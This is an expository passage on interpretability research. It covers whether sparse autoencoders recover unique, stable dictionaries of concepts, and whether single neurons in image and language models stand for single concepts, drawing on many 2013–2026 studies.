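The conjunctions are sparser by either count, so they have the lower loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a version with three colours and three shapes, where the attributes need six entries and the conjunctions nine. With ten of each, they would need 20 and 100, and a dictionary of 20 entries could not hold all the conjunctions. Whether an SAE learns "red" or "red circle" can therefore depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher sets in advance. In a TopK design it can also depend on k. If k is 1, only the conjunctions reconstruct the inputs, but if k is 2, both dictionaries do so perfectly and have the same loss.

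A criterion that tested reconstruction of unseen combinations would favour the attribute dictionary. If training had included no blue squares, this dictionary could still reconstruct one from "blue" and "square", but the conjunction dictionary would have no entry for it. The SAE objective does not measure this ability because it is computed only on the training inputs.

### When is the answer unique?

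Sparse coding is older than SAEs, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it has a unique solution. One condition uses the coherence μ of a dictionary, the largest absolute cosine between any two entries. If an activation has a code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active entries, no other code for it is as sparse.

The attributes are at right angles, so μ is zero and there is no limit. Among the conjunctions, "red circle" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.5, which puts the limit at 1.5. A code with one active entry is therefore unique, but a code with two may not be. For example, an image with both a red circle and a blue square might give the activation (1, 1, 1, 1). We can build this from "red circle" and "blue square" or from "red square" and "blue circle", so even someone who knew the correct dictionary could not tell which code was right.

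Real dictionaries usually have many more entries than the activations have dimensions, so some entries must overlap. With 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound, a geometric limit, implies that μ is at least about 0.033. The guarantee can then cover at most 15 active entries, but Nelson and colleagues use 40 in their experiments with dictionaries of this size. A less demanding condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the entries in every small combination to be nearly at right angles to one another. But there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 entries from 4,096, so nobody can check them all.

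Recovering the dictionary as well as the codes takes further assumptions:

- The dictionary has the right number of entries. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents.
- The sparsity level is right. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, report an experiment with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when k was 20 but only 23.4% when k was 50.
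- Concepts occur in varied combinations. In the version that Nelson and colleagues use, two inputs must sometimes share any given entry and no other. This fails whenever one concept implies another, since two pictures of dogs are also two pictures of animals.

### A new seed gives a different dictionary

An SAE's loss, unlike a linear probe's, isn't convex, so training can reach many different solutions depending on the random seed that sets the initial weights. To measure how much this matters, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed.

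The order of the entries is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs each entry in one SAE with an entry in the other and maximizes the average cosine. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. An entry counted as shared if both runs paired it with the same entry and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their entries. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

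Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every entry had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some entries must recur much more reliably than others.

Some of the unshared entries were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only that other SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the citation entry existed.

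More training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the code overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

### Are larger dictionaries more complete?

Changing the size of the dictionary changes what the entries stand for. One early SAE had a single entry for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as characters. A larger SAE had three entries for base64 text, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail.

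Leask and colleagues tested the stronger claim that SAEs find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they "stitched" entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 entries trained on GPT-2 Small. If adding an entry lowers the reconstruction error, the entry carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice.

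Entries with a cosine below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 entries fell below that threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had cosines of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 when that entry was active and by 0.48 when it wasn't.

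Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE's entries were atomic by training a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on them. It approximated each of the 49,152 entries by combining about four of 2,304 new directions. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The new directions also resembled the entries of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE, as we would expect if larger SAEs store conjunctions of what smaller ones store separately.

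The stitching result is strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but the meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that dictionary entries are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the SAE's directions, and because it was also trained for sparsity, it may share the SAE's biases. A network could also use "Einstein" as a single unit even though its direction resembles a sum of others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

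### Entries with hidden exceptions

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a problem that is related to splitting but more troublesome. They studied whether SAEs have entries for the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answers are known. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one entry responded to most words that start with S, but not to "short". A different entry, for the word "short", responded instead.

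Sparsity can lead the dictionary entry for a specific concept to absorb a more general one. If (1, 0) is the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) is the direction for "short", the word "short" has activation (1, 1) because it has both properties. A dictionary with one entry per property needs two active entries to represent it. If the second entry becomes (0.71, 0.71), it includes "starts with S" and can represent the word by itself, so the first entry can stay off.

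Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. They then made the second feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with the first, present in 25%. The SAE combined the two directions in one entry and switched off the other entry whenever both features were present. Separate entries for this pair would have used an average of 0.30 active entries per input, compared with 0.25 after absorption. They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so better training would not prevent it.

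In Gemma, the "short" entry had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the main entry's. But it was about five times as active on the word "short", so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Setting this entry to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had little effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the probe's direction from the entry.

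They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. Absorption matters most when someone uses an entry as a detector. If an entry splits into "capital L" and "lowercase l", we can check both and lose nothing. But an entry for deception that did not activate on one kind of deception could look correct on every example a researcher checked.

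### Each design assumes a geometry

So far, we have assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of σ adds assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and that an SAE tends to miss concepts arranged differently.

In the ReLU design, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation's values exceeds a threshold, so it is active for every point on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose "small", "medium" and "large" lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. Any threshold that includes 2 also includes either 1 or 3, so no single entry can be active for "medium" alone. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each entry, has the same limitation.

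In TopK, an entry is active only if it is among the k largest, which allows more flexible boundaries. But every input gets the same number of active entries, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others. Truth may need only one dimension, while researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two.

| Design | How concepts must be separable | Can concepts differ in dimension? |
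|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | by a flat boundary | yes |
| TopK | by angle | no |

Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that broke these assumptions, in both artificial data and real activations. They designed an SAE that allows for curved boundaries and differing dimensions, and it found concepts the others had missed. They don't present it as a universal replacement, because the best design depends on how the network arranges its concepts, which researchers want to use an SAE to learn.

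*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the SAE family with methods that treat concepts as points. To represent the circle of weekdays, an SAE uses a group of directions whose combinations cover the plane of the circle. A point-based method would place landmarks around the circle and describe each activation as a blend of them.

### Plausible labels for an untrained network

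Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can describe its entries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then used the descriptions to predict which words would activate each entry.

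In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

In a random network, each word still has its own consistent starting vector. The control suggests that the random layers may preserve enough of this vector for an SAE to find entries for individual words. These entries can accurately describe a random network's activations, but they capture facts about the text. However, Heap and colleagues found that entries in trained models responded to more different words in later layers, as we would expect if the entries became more abstract, while most entries in random models continued to respond to only one or a few words.

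### Do the unstable entries matter?

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), treats disagreement between seeds as a problem to solve. They match the entries of two SAEs and average the similarity of the matched pairs. They report an average of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations with suitable design choices. In artificial data with known features, this score was a good guide to whether an SAE had found those features.

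The figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because it is an average cosine and theirs are shares of entries above a threshold. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the entries would pass a threshold of 0.7. The studies also used different models, dictionary sizes and training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at individual entries instead of averages. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

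The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of words, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They tended to respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation, while stable entries more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Removing unstable entries harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Most of what the SAE captured was therefore reproducible, but the unstable entries could still include a concept that rarely matters.

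Other designs were more stable, but at some cost to reconstruction:

| Design | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable entries had anything in common between runs. The weekday circle shows how they could. Three directions in its plane, 120 degrees apart, can reproduce any point on the circle with at most two active entries. A second run could learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees and reproduce the circle equally well, but the closest cosine between the two sets would be 0.5. The two runs would share no entries under the 0.7 rule, even though their entries span the same plane.

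The results for GPT-2 partly fit this picture. The space spanned by one run's unstable entries also accounted well for the unstable entries of other runs. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 known features to a plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always did. However, the unstable entries in GPT-2 were spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A space that large would capture much of any set of directions, so the overlap between runs is less striking than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable entry arises this way.

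Where their explanation applies, the disagreement between runs is less serious, because a simple rule converts one run's description of the plane into the other's, much as a formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The plane is then a better candidate for a unit than any single direction in it.

### More data and a cheaper test

Some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. They counted an entry as matched if the encoder and decoder pairings gave it the same counterpart, and as recovered if both cosines were also at least 0.7. BatchTopK, in the table, is a form of TopK that distributes its active entries across many inputs.

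| Activations used | BatchTopK, matched | BatchTopK, recovered | ReLU, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

When trained on 50 million activations, the SAEs reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, although most of their entries still differed noticeably. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has settled on particular entries. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually match one trained on all of it, but the proof requires the best dictionary to be unique. If it isn't, more data may not produce agreement. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words or word pieces.

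Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability in a single run. The best single sign was crowding, an entry's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable entry from Pythia-70M, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time. Activation frequency did so only 61% of the time, and six measurements combined did so 87% of the time.

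Crowded entries matched more often across runs, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought entries in a crowded region would have more freedom to rotate, while an isolated direction should appear in every run. The matches seem to be real, and not just a result of having more directions nearby to match. Matched entries were active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had a correlation of almost zero. This finding fits poorly with the idea that instability comes mainly from rotation within crowded regions, although a space with few dimensions need not be crowded.

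### Designing for a unique answer

To make SAEs identifiable, Nelson and colleagues modified TopK to allow negative numbers in the code, penalise overlap between entries likely to be active together, and give the encoder several steps to find a good code. In the colour-and-shape example with k = 2, the overlap penalty would favour the attributes, because "red circle" and "red square" overlap and the attributes don't.

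They prove that two such SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct the data well enough, overlap is low for the combinations that occur, and those combinations are varied enough. They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, since different codes can reconstruct the same data from the same entries. Their experiments therefore measured the stability of both dictionaries and codes. The table gives the average cosine between matched entries, then the overlap between the sets of entries that two SAEs activate for the same input. A 1 on either measure is a perfect match.

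| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 |
| With negative numbers | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 |
| Also with overlap penalty | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 |
| Also with several encoder steps | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.38 |

Each artificial data point combined a few of 4,096 random directions, and the full method gave nearly identical results on every run. On Pythia, its results varied slightly more between runs than plain TopK's did, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, in which case there may be no unique dictionary to find.

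Squires and Ravikumar's general theory shows where such assumptions enter. A change to the concepts leaves the answer uncertain only if it keeps their distribution within the class the researcher has assumed and the assumed link from concepts to activations can compensate for it. In independent component analysis, the link can compensate for any invertible linear map, but unless the factors follow bell curves, only reordering and rescaling also keep them independent.

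The same reasoning applies to coloured shapes. If we assume one colour and one shape are always present together, the attributes qualify as concepts and the conjunctions don't. If we assume only one concept is present at a time, the reverse is true. Each assumption can lead to a unique answer, and the activations are compatible with both.

### Truth or a shared bias?

If every run produced the same dictionary, that would establish statistical identifiability, but the runs might agree only because they share a bias. For example, a method that always returned the network's neurons would produce the same dictionary every time, whatever the neurons stood for. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also kept the order of the training data fixed, which probably makes agreement between seeds easier to reach.

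When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable entries collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one better than description scores did. The two networks had the same architecture and the SAEs had the same objective, so at least some of the stability in the trained model must come from what GPT-2 learned.

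This doesn't show that the stable entries are the network's own units, because a bias towards sparsity can also affect how an SAE divides up what the network has learned. A trained network might represent colour and shape separately, and every SAE might still combine them into the same colour-shape entries. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise note that an entry's recurrence across runs does not validate its meaning. In artificial data, agreement and correctness go together when the data have the structure the SAE assumes. But when one concept implies another, the dictionary with absorption has the lower loss, so successful runs should agree on it even though it doesn't match the true features.

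Varying the seed tests only one of the choices behind a dictionary. We would have more reason to think an entry reflects the network if it also survived changes in dictionary size, sparsity and σ, since those choices determine whether the dictionary contains "red" or "red circle". Its label would still need testing against the concept itself. An entry for "starts with S" could recur in every run but never activate on "short", and we would discover this only by testing that word.

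## Do single neurons stand for single concepts?

Different training runs of an SAE can produce different sparse dictionaries for the same network. Researchers who label neurons avoid this problem because a network has only one set of neurons. But a neuron may still not stand for a single concept, and two early studies of image classifiers seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

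### Neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron and looked for something they had in common. They then did the same for random directions, which mix all the neurons in a layer. The random directions seemed just as meaningful. For example, the top images for one were dogs with brown heads.

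In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared single neurons with about 1,200 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, that people had marked in images. For each neuron, they found the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how well these overlapped with the regions marked for each concept. A neuron counted as a detector for the concept it matched best if their intersection over union was above 0.04. Randomly rotating the axes of one layer preserved all the information in the layer but reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by about 80%.

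Both results can be true of the same layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, ten dog photographs give the activations (1, 0) to (10, 0), and eight car photographs give (0, 1) to (0, 8). Each photograph's activation along the direction (0.71, 0.71) is 0.71 times its nonzero value. The top two photographs are both dogs, so someone who looked only at those would label the direction "dog". But the direction is active on all 18 photographs, so its intersection over union with "dog" is 10/18, or 0.56, compared with 1 for the first neuron, which is active on only the ten dog photographs.

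*Network Dissection* therefore gives better evidence that the neuron axes are special, as we would expect in a layer whose operations treat each neuron separately. Szegedy and colleagues could easily find a concept to fit each set of images because they could make up a new one each time. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed list, but their method would miss any concept that wasn't on it.

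### A neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts, while monosemantic neurons respond to only one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives the example of 4e:55, a neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier Google built in 2014. The paper describes this neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic argued that individual neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find other units.

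The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Even two neurons can represent five concepts if each concept has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. The first neuron's value then changes with all five. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that concepts packed this way can be mistaken for one another. If the first and third concepts are present together, their directions add up to a weaker version of the second. The packing works best for concepts that rarely occur together, which could be why cats and cars share a neuron.

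In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata rejected his earlier reading of neuron 4e:55. He now thinks it detects V shapes, such as the outline of a cat's pointed face or of a car's front seen at an angle. According to a passage of the essay quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Cammarata had studied the same grid of cat and car images for years before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might all show. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes inhibit it.

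### Discovered or invented?

Goodman's argument implies that any set of images has something in common, so finding a description that covers both cats and cars is weak evidence that the neuron detects what is described. Better evidence comes from testing the neuron on images for which the old and new descriptions predict different responses. The results in the table come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

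| Image | "Cats and cars" predicts | "V shape" predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat's face | active | active | active |
| Corner of a pool table | inactive | active | active |
| Nose of a bullet train | inactive | active | active |
| Dobermann's face | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Snail's shell | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Only the pool table and the train favour the new description. Cats and cars with no visible V would also help decide between the two, because the old description predicts that the neuron will respond to them and the new one doesn't. All such tests are stronger evidence if the researcher settles on the description before seeing how the neuron responds.

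According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If the neuron detected only the V, a plain V of the same size and contrast should activate it as strongly as a cat's face does. If the face activates it more, the neuron also carries some information about cats.

In another case, the unifying property is harder to dismiss as an invention. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to base64 strings, and he thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of things. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. Decoding base64 is a fixed procedure with no room for creative interpretation, and the strings could easily have decoded to something else.

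Researchers can check the person or model that writes the descriptions by presenting the top images for neurons and for random directions, mixed together and unlabeled. If the describer finds a unifying property equally often for both, the descriptions reflect its skill at finding patterns more than anything special about neurons.

Even a label chosen in good faith can depend on the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, using several sets of text. The top sentences from one set often suggested a clear concept, but those from another set suggested a different one. Random directions showed the same pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of English in each set. We could mislabel neuron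 4e:55 in the same way. We might label it "cat" if we had only photographs of pets and "car" if we had only photographs of traffic, although "V shape" would fit both.

Yan and colleagues address a narrower kind of instability. They label a neuron repeatedly on random resamples of one data set, then report a set of candidate labels that contains the best one with a chosen probability. This shows how much a label depends on chance, but resampling can't add concepts that the data set lacks, such as streets in a collection of pet photographs.

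*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* reports that, across 40 combinations of data set, model and SAE, more stable units also tended to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71. These units came from SAEs, so the result may not hold for neurons. The correlation is also imperfect, so some stable units may still have several meanings.

### How many neurons have one main job?

Cammarata makes a much broader claim about language models. Neurons in many recent models can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

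He contrasts this with a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz objects that the two figures are not comparable. The 2023 project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. Since GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard of judgement. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron and then tried to predict its activations from that description. A neuron could have one main meaning and still fail this test if the description was poor.

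Cammarata acknowledges that his numbers depend on how he treats weak activations and on what he counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting the weak responses adds related meanings. He thinks the exact percentage matters less than why several things share a neuron.

His own answer is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one input comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but like Goodman's coloured discs, the three inputs need not share any one property. Whether the neuron has a single meaning depends on whether we define that meaning by its single training history or by the inputs it detects.

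Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples look polysemantic. This objection doesn't affect Cammarata's case against superposition. If concepts share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, the pairings should be arbitrary. But "diy" and "do it yourself" are clearly related. Even related concepts can be too varied for one label, though. Someone using the "iy" neuron to detect do-it-yourself projects would get false alarms from other words containing those letters.

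Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding the rest. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he found 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as a single one for many kinds of car, and larger versions split these into more specific ones. SAE entries split in a similar way as dictionaries grow. Even if every neuron stood for one concept, the size of the network would partly determine which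 concepts had a neuron.

### What counts as monosemantic?

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies five criteria that researchers use for monosemanticity, and argues that a unit can meet some and fail others. Different evidence would count against 4e:55 meeting each criterion.

| A monosemantic unit... | Evidence against 4e:55 |
|---|---|
| responds to a coherent set of inputs | cats and pool tables have little in common beyond an outline |
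| reliably detects one concept | some V shapes leave it inactive |
| has a short description | none, if "V shape" is accurate |
| plays one causal role | later layers use it in unrelated ways for cats and for cars |
| cannot be split further | separate "cat" and "car" parts explain its effects better |

The paper defines monosemanticity using only the last two criteria, which it states more carefully. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. This definition resolves some disagreements, because a neuron with a long description could still be monosemantic. But someone still has to choose the level of detail. An engineer checking how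 the network detects edges might stop at "V shape", while one investigating why it confuses cats with foxes might need to go further.

A numerical score doesn't avoid the choice. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) measures how a neuron in a small artificial network responds to each concept on its own, and calculates

r = largest response / sum of all positive responses

The paper calls a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, and acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary. Whether a neuron qualifies depends at least as much on the list of concepts. Suppose a neuron's response is 5 to a cat's face, 4 to a car's front and 1 to the corner of a pool table. Its r is 0.5 if these are three separate concepts on the list, but 1 if the list has one entry for V shapes instead. The researchers know which list is right for an artificial network because they built the concepts into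 it, but people disagree about the right list for InceptionV1.

### Judging a neuron by what it does

A causal criterion focuses on a neuron's effects rather than the inputs that activate it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group its strong activations into "modes" with similar causes and effects. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

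They also tested whether short descriptions could predict a neuron's behaviour. A language model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a description as broad as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. In a harder test, the model had to predict the neuron's strong activations word by word. Using these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

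Studying only strong activations is safe only if the weak ones matter little. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But this model sends each word to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, and the test left out one expert that is always active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that expert, and the same rule then kept about 18% of active neurons, up from about 8%.

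The same post tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Researchers therefore have many more neurons to understand in larger models, even though the share is smaller.

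A neuron can seem simpler when we look only at its output. In most transformers, neurons sit in blocks called MLPs, and a neuron with activation a(x) adds a(x)w to the residual stream. The vector w is the same for every input, so the neuron always changes the stream along one line, in a direction set by the sign of a(x). Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated these contributions into words in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

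Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the output "John" more likely both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic if we judge it by its inputs, since hacking tools and the Bible have little in common, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An automatic description of its inputs doesn't mention John.

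This unity comes partly from the architecture, because w is fixed. The vector also rarely mixes unrelated concepts, which is more informative because it could have favoured both "John" and "purple". But an output word doesn't always stand for a single concept. The program and the evangelist share only a name, so a researcher looking for a neuron about Christianity would still have reason to call this one polysemantic.

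In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

### Circuits made of neurons

Most tasks involve many neurons, so researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on a task. They often build circuits from SAE entries because they expect single neurons to mix too many concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has".

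They measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb. To test a circuit C, they replaced every activation outside it with that unit's average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ means that every unit has its average value. Suppose the difference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after averaging the circuit and leaving the rest intact. It should be close to zero, because otherwise other parts of the model can also do the task.

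In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. A circuit of these neurons was as sparse as one made of SAE entries. Neurons also reproduce the layer exactly, whereas an SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the MLP's output, which sums the neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, where the nonlinearity gives the axes a special status, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

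Circuit size also depended on the method used to rank neurons. With integrated gradients, which gradually changes a neuron's value and adds up the estimated effects, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which estimates each neuron's effect from a linear approximation of the model. They checked every circuit on the original model, so the approximation doesn't explain the better scores. Integrated gradients had failed to find the best neurons. A large circuit can therefore result from a poor search as well as from a poor choice of units.

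A sparse circuit doesn't require monosemantic neurons. A neuron could help choose between "have" and "has" in these sentences and do something unrelated elsewhere, and the grammar test wouldn't reveal it. A concept also doesn't have to belong to a single neuron. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons carried out intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and that altering those sets could change the model's answer. The best match for "the state this city is in" was therefore a group of neurons.

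## Can interventions pick out the correct mapping?

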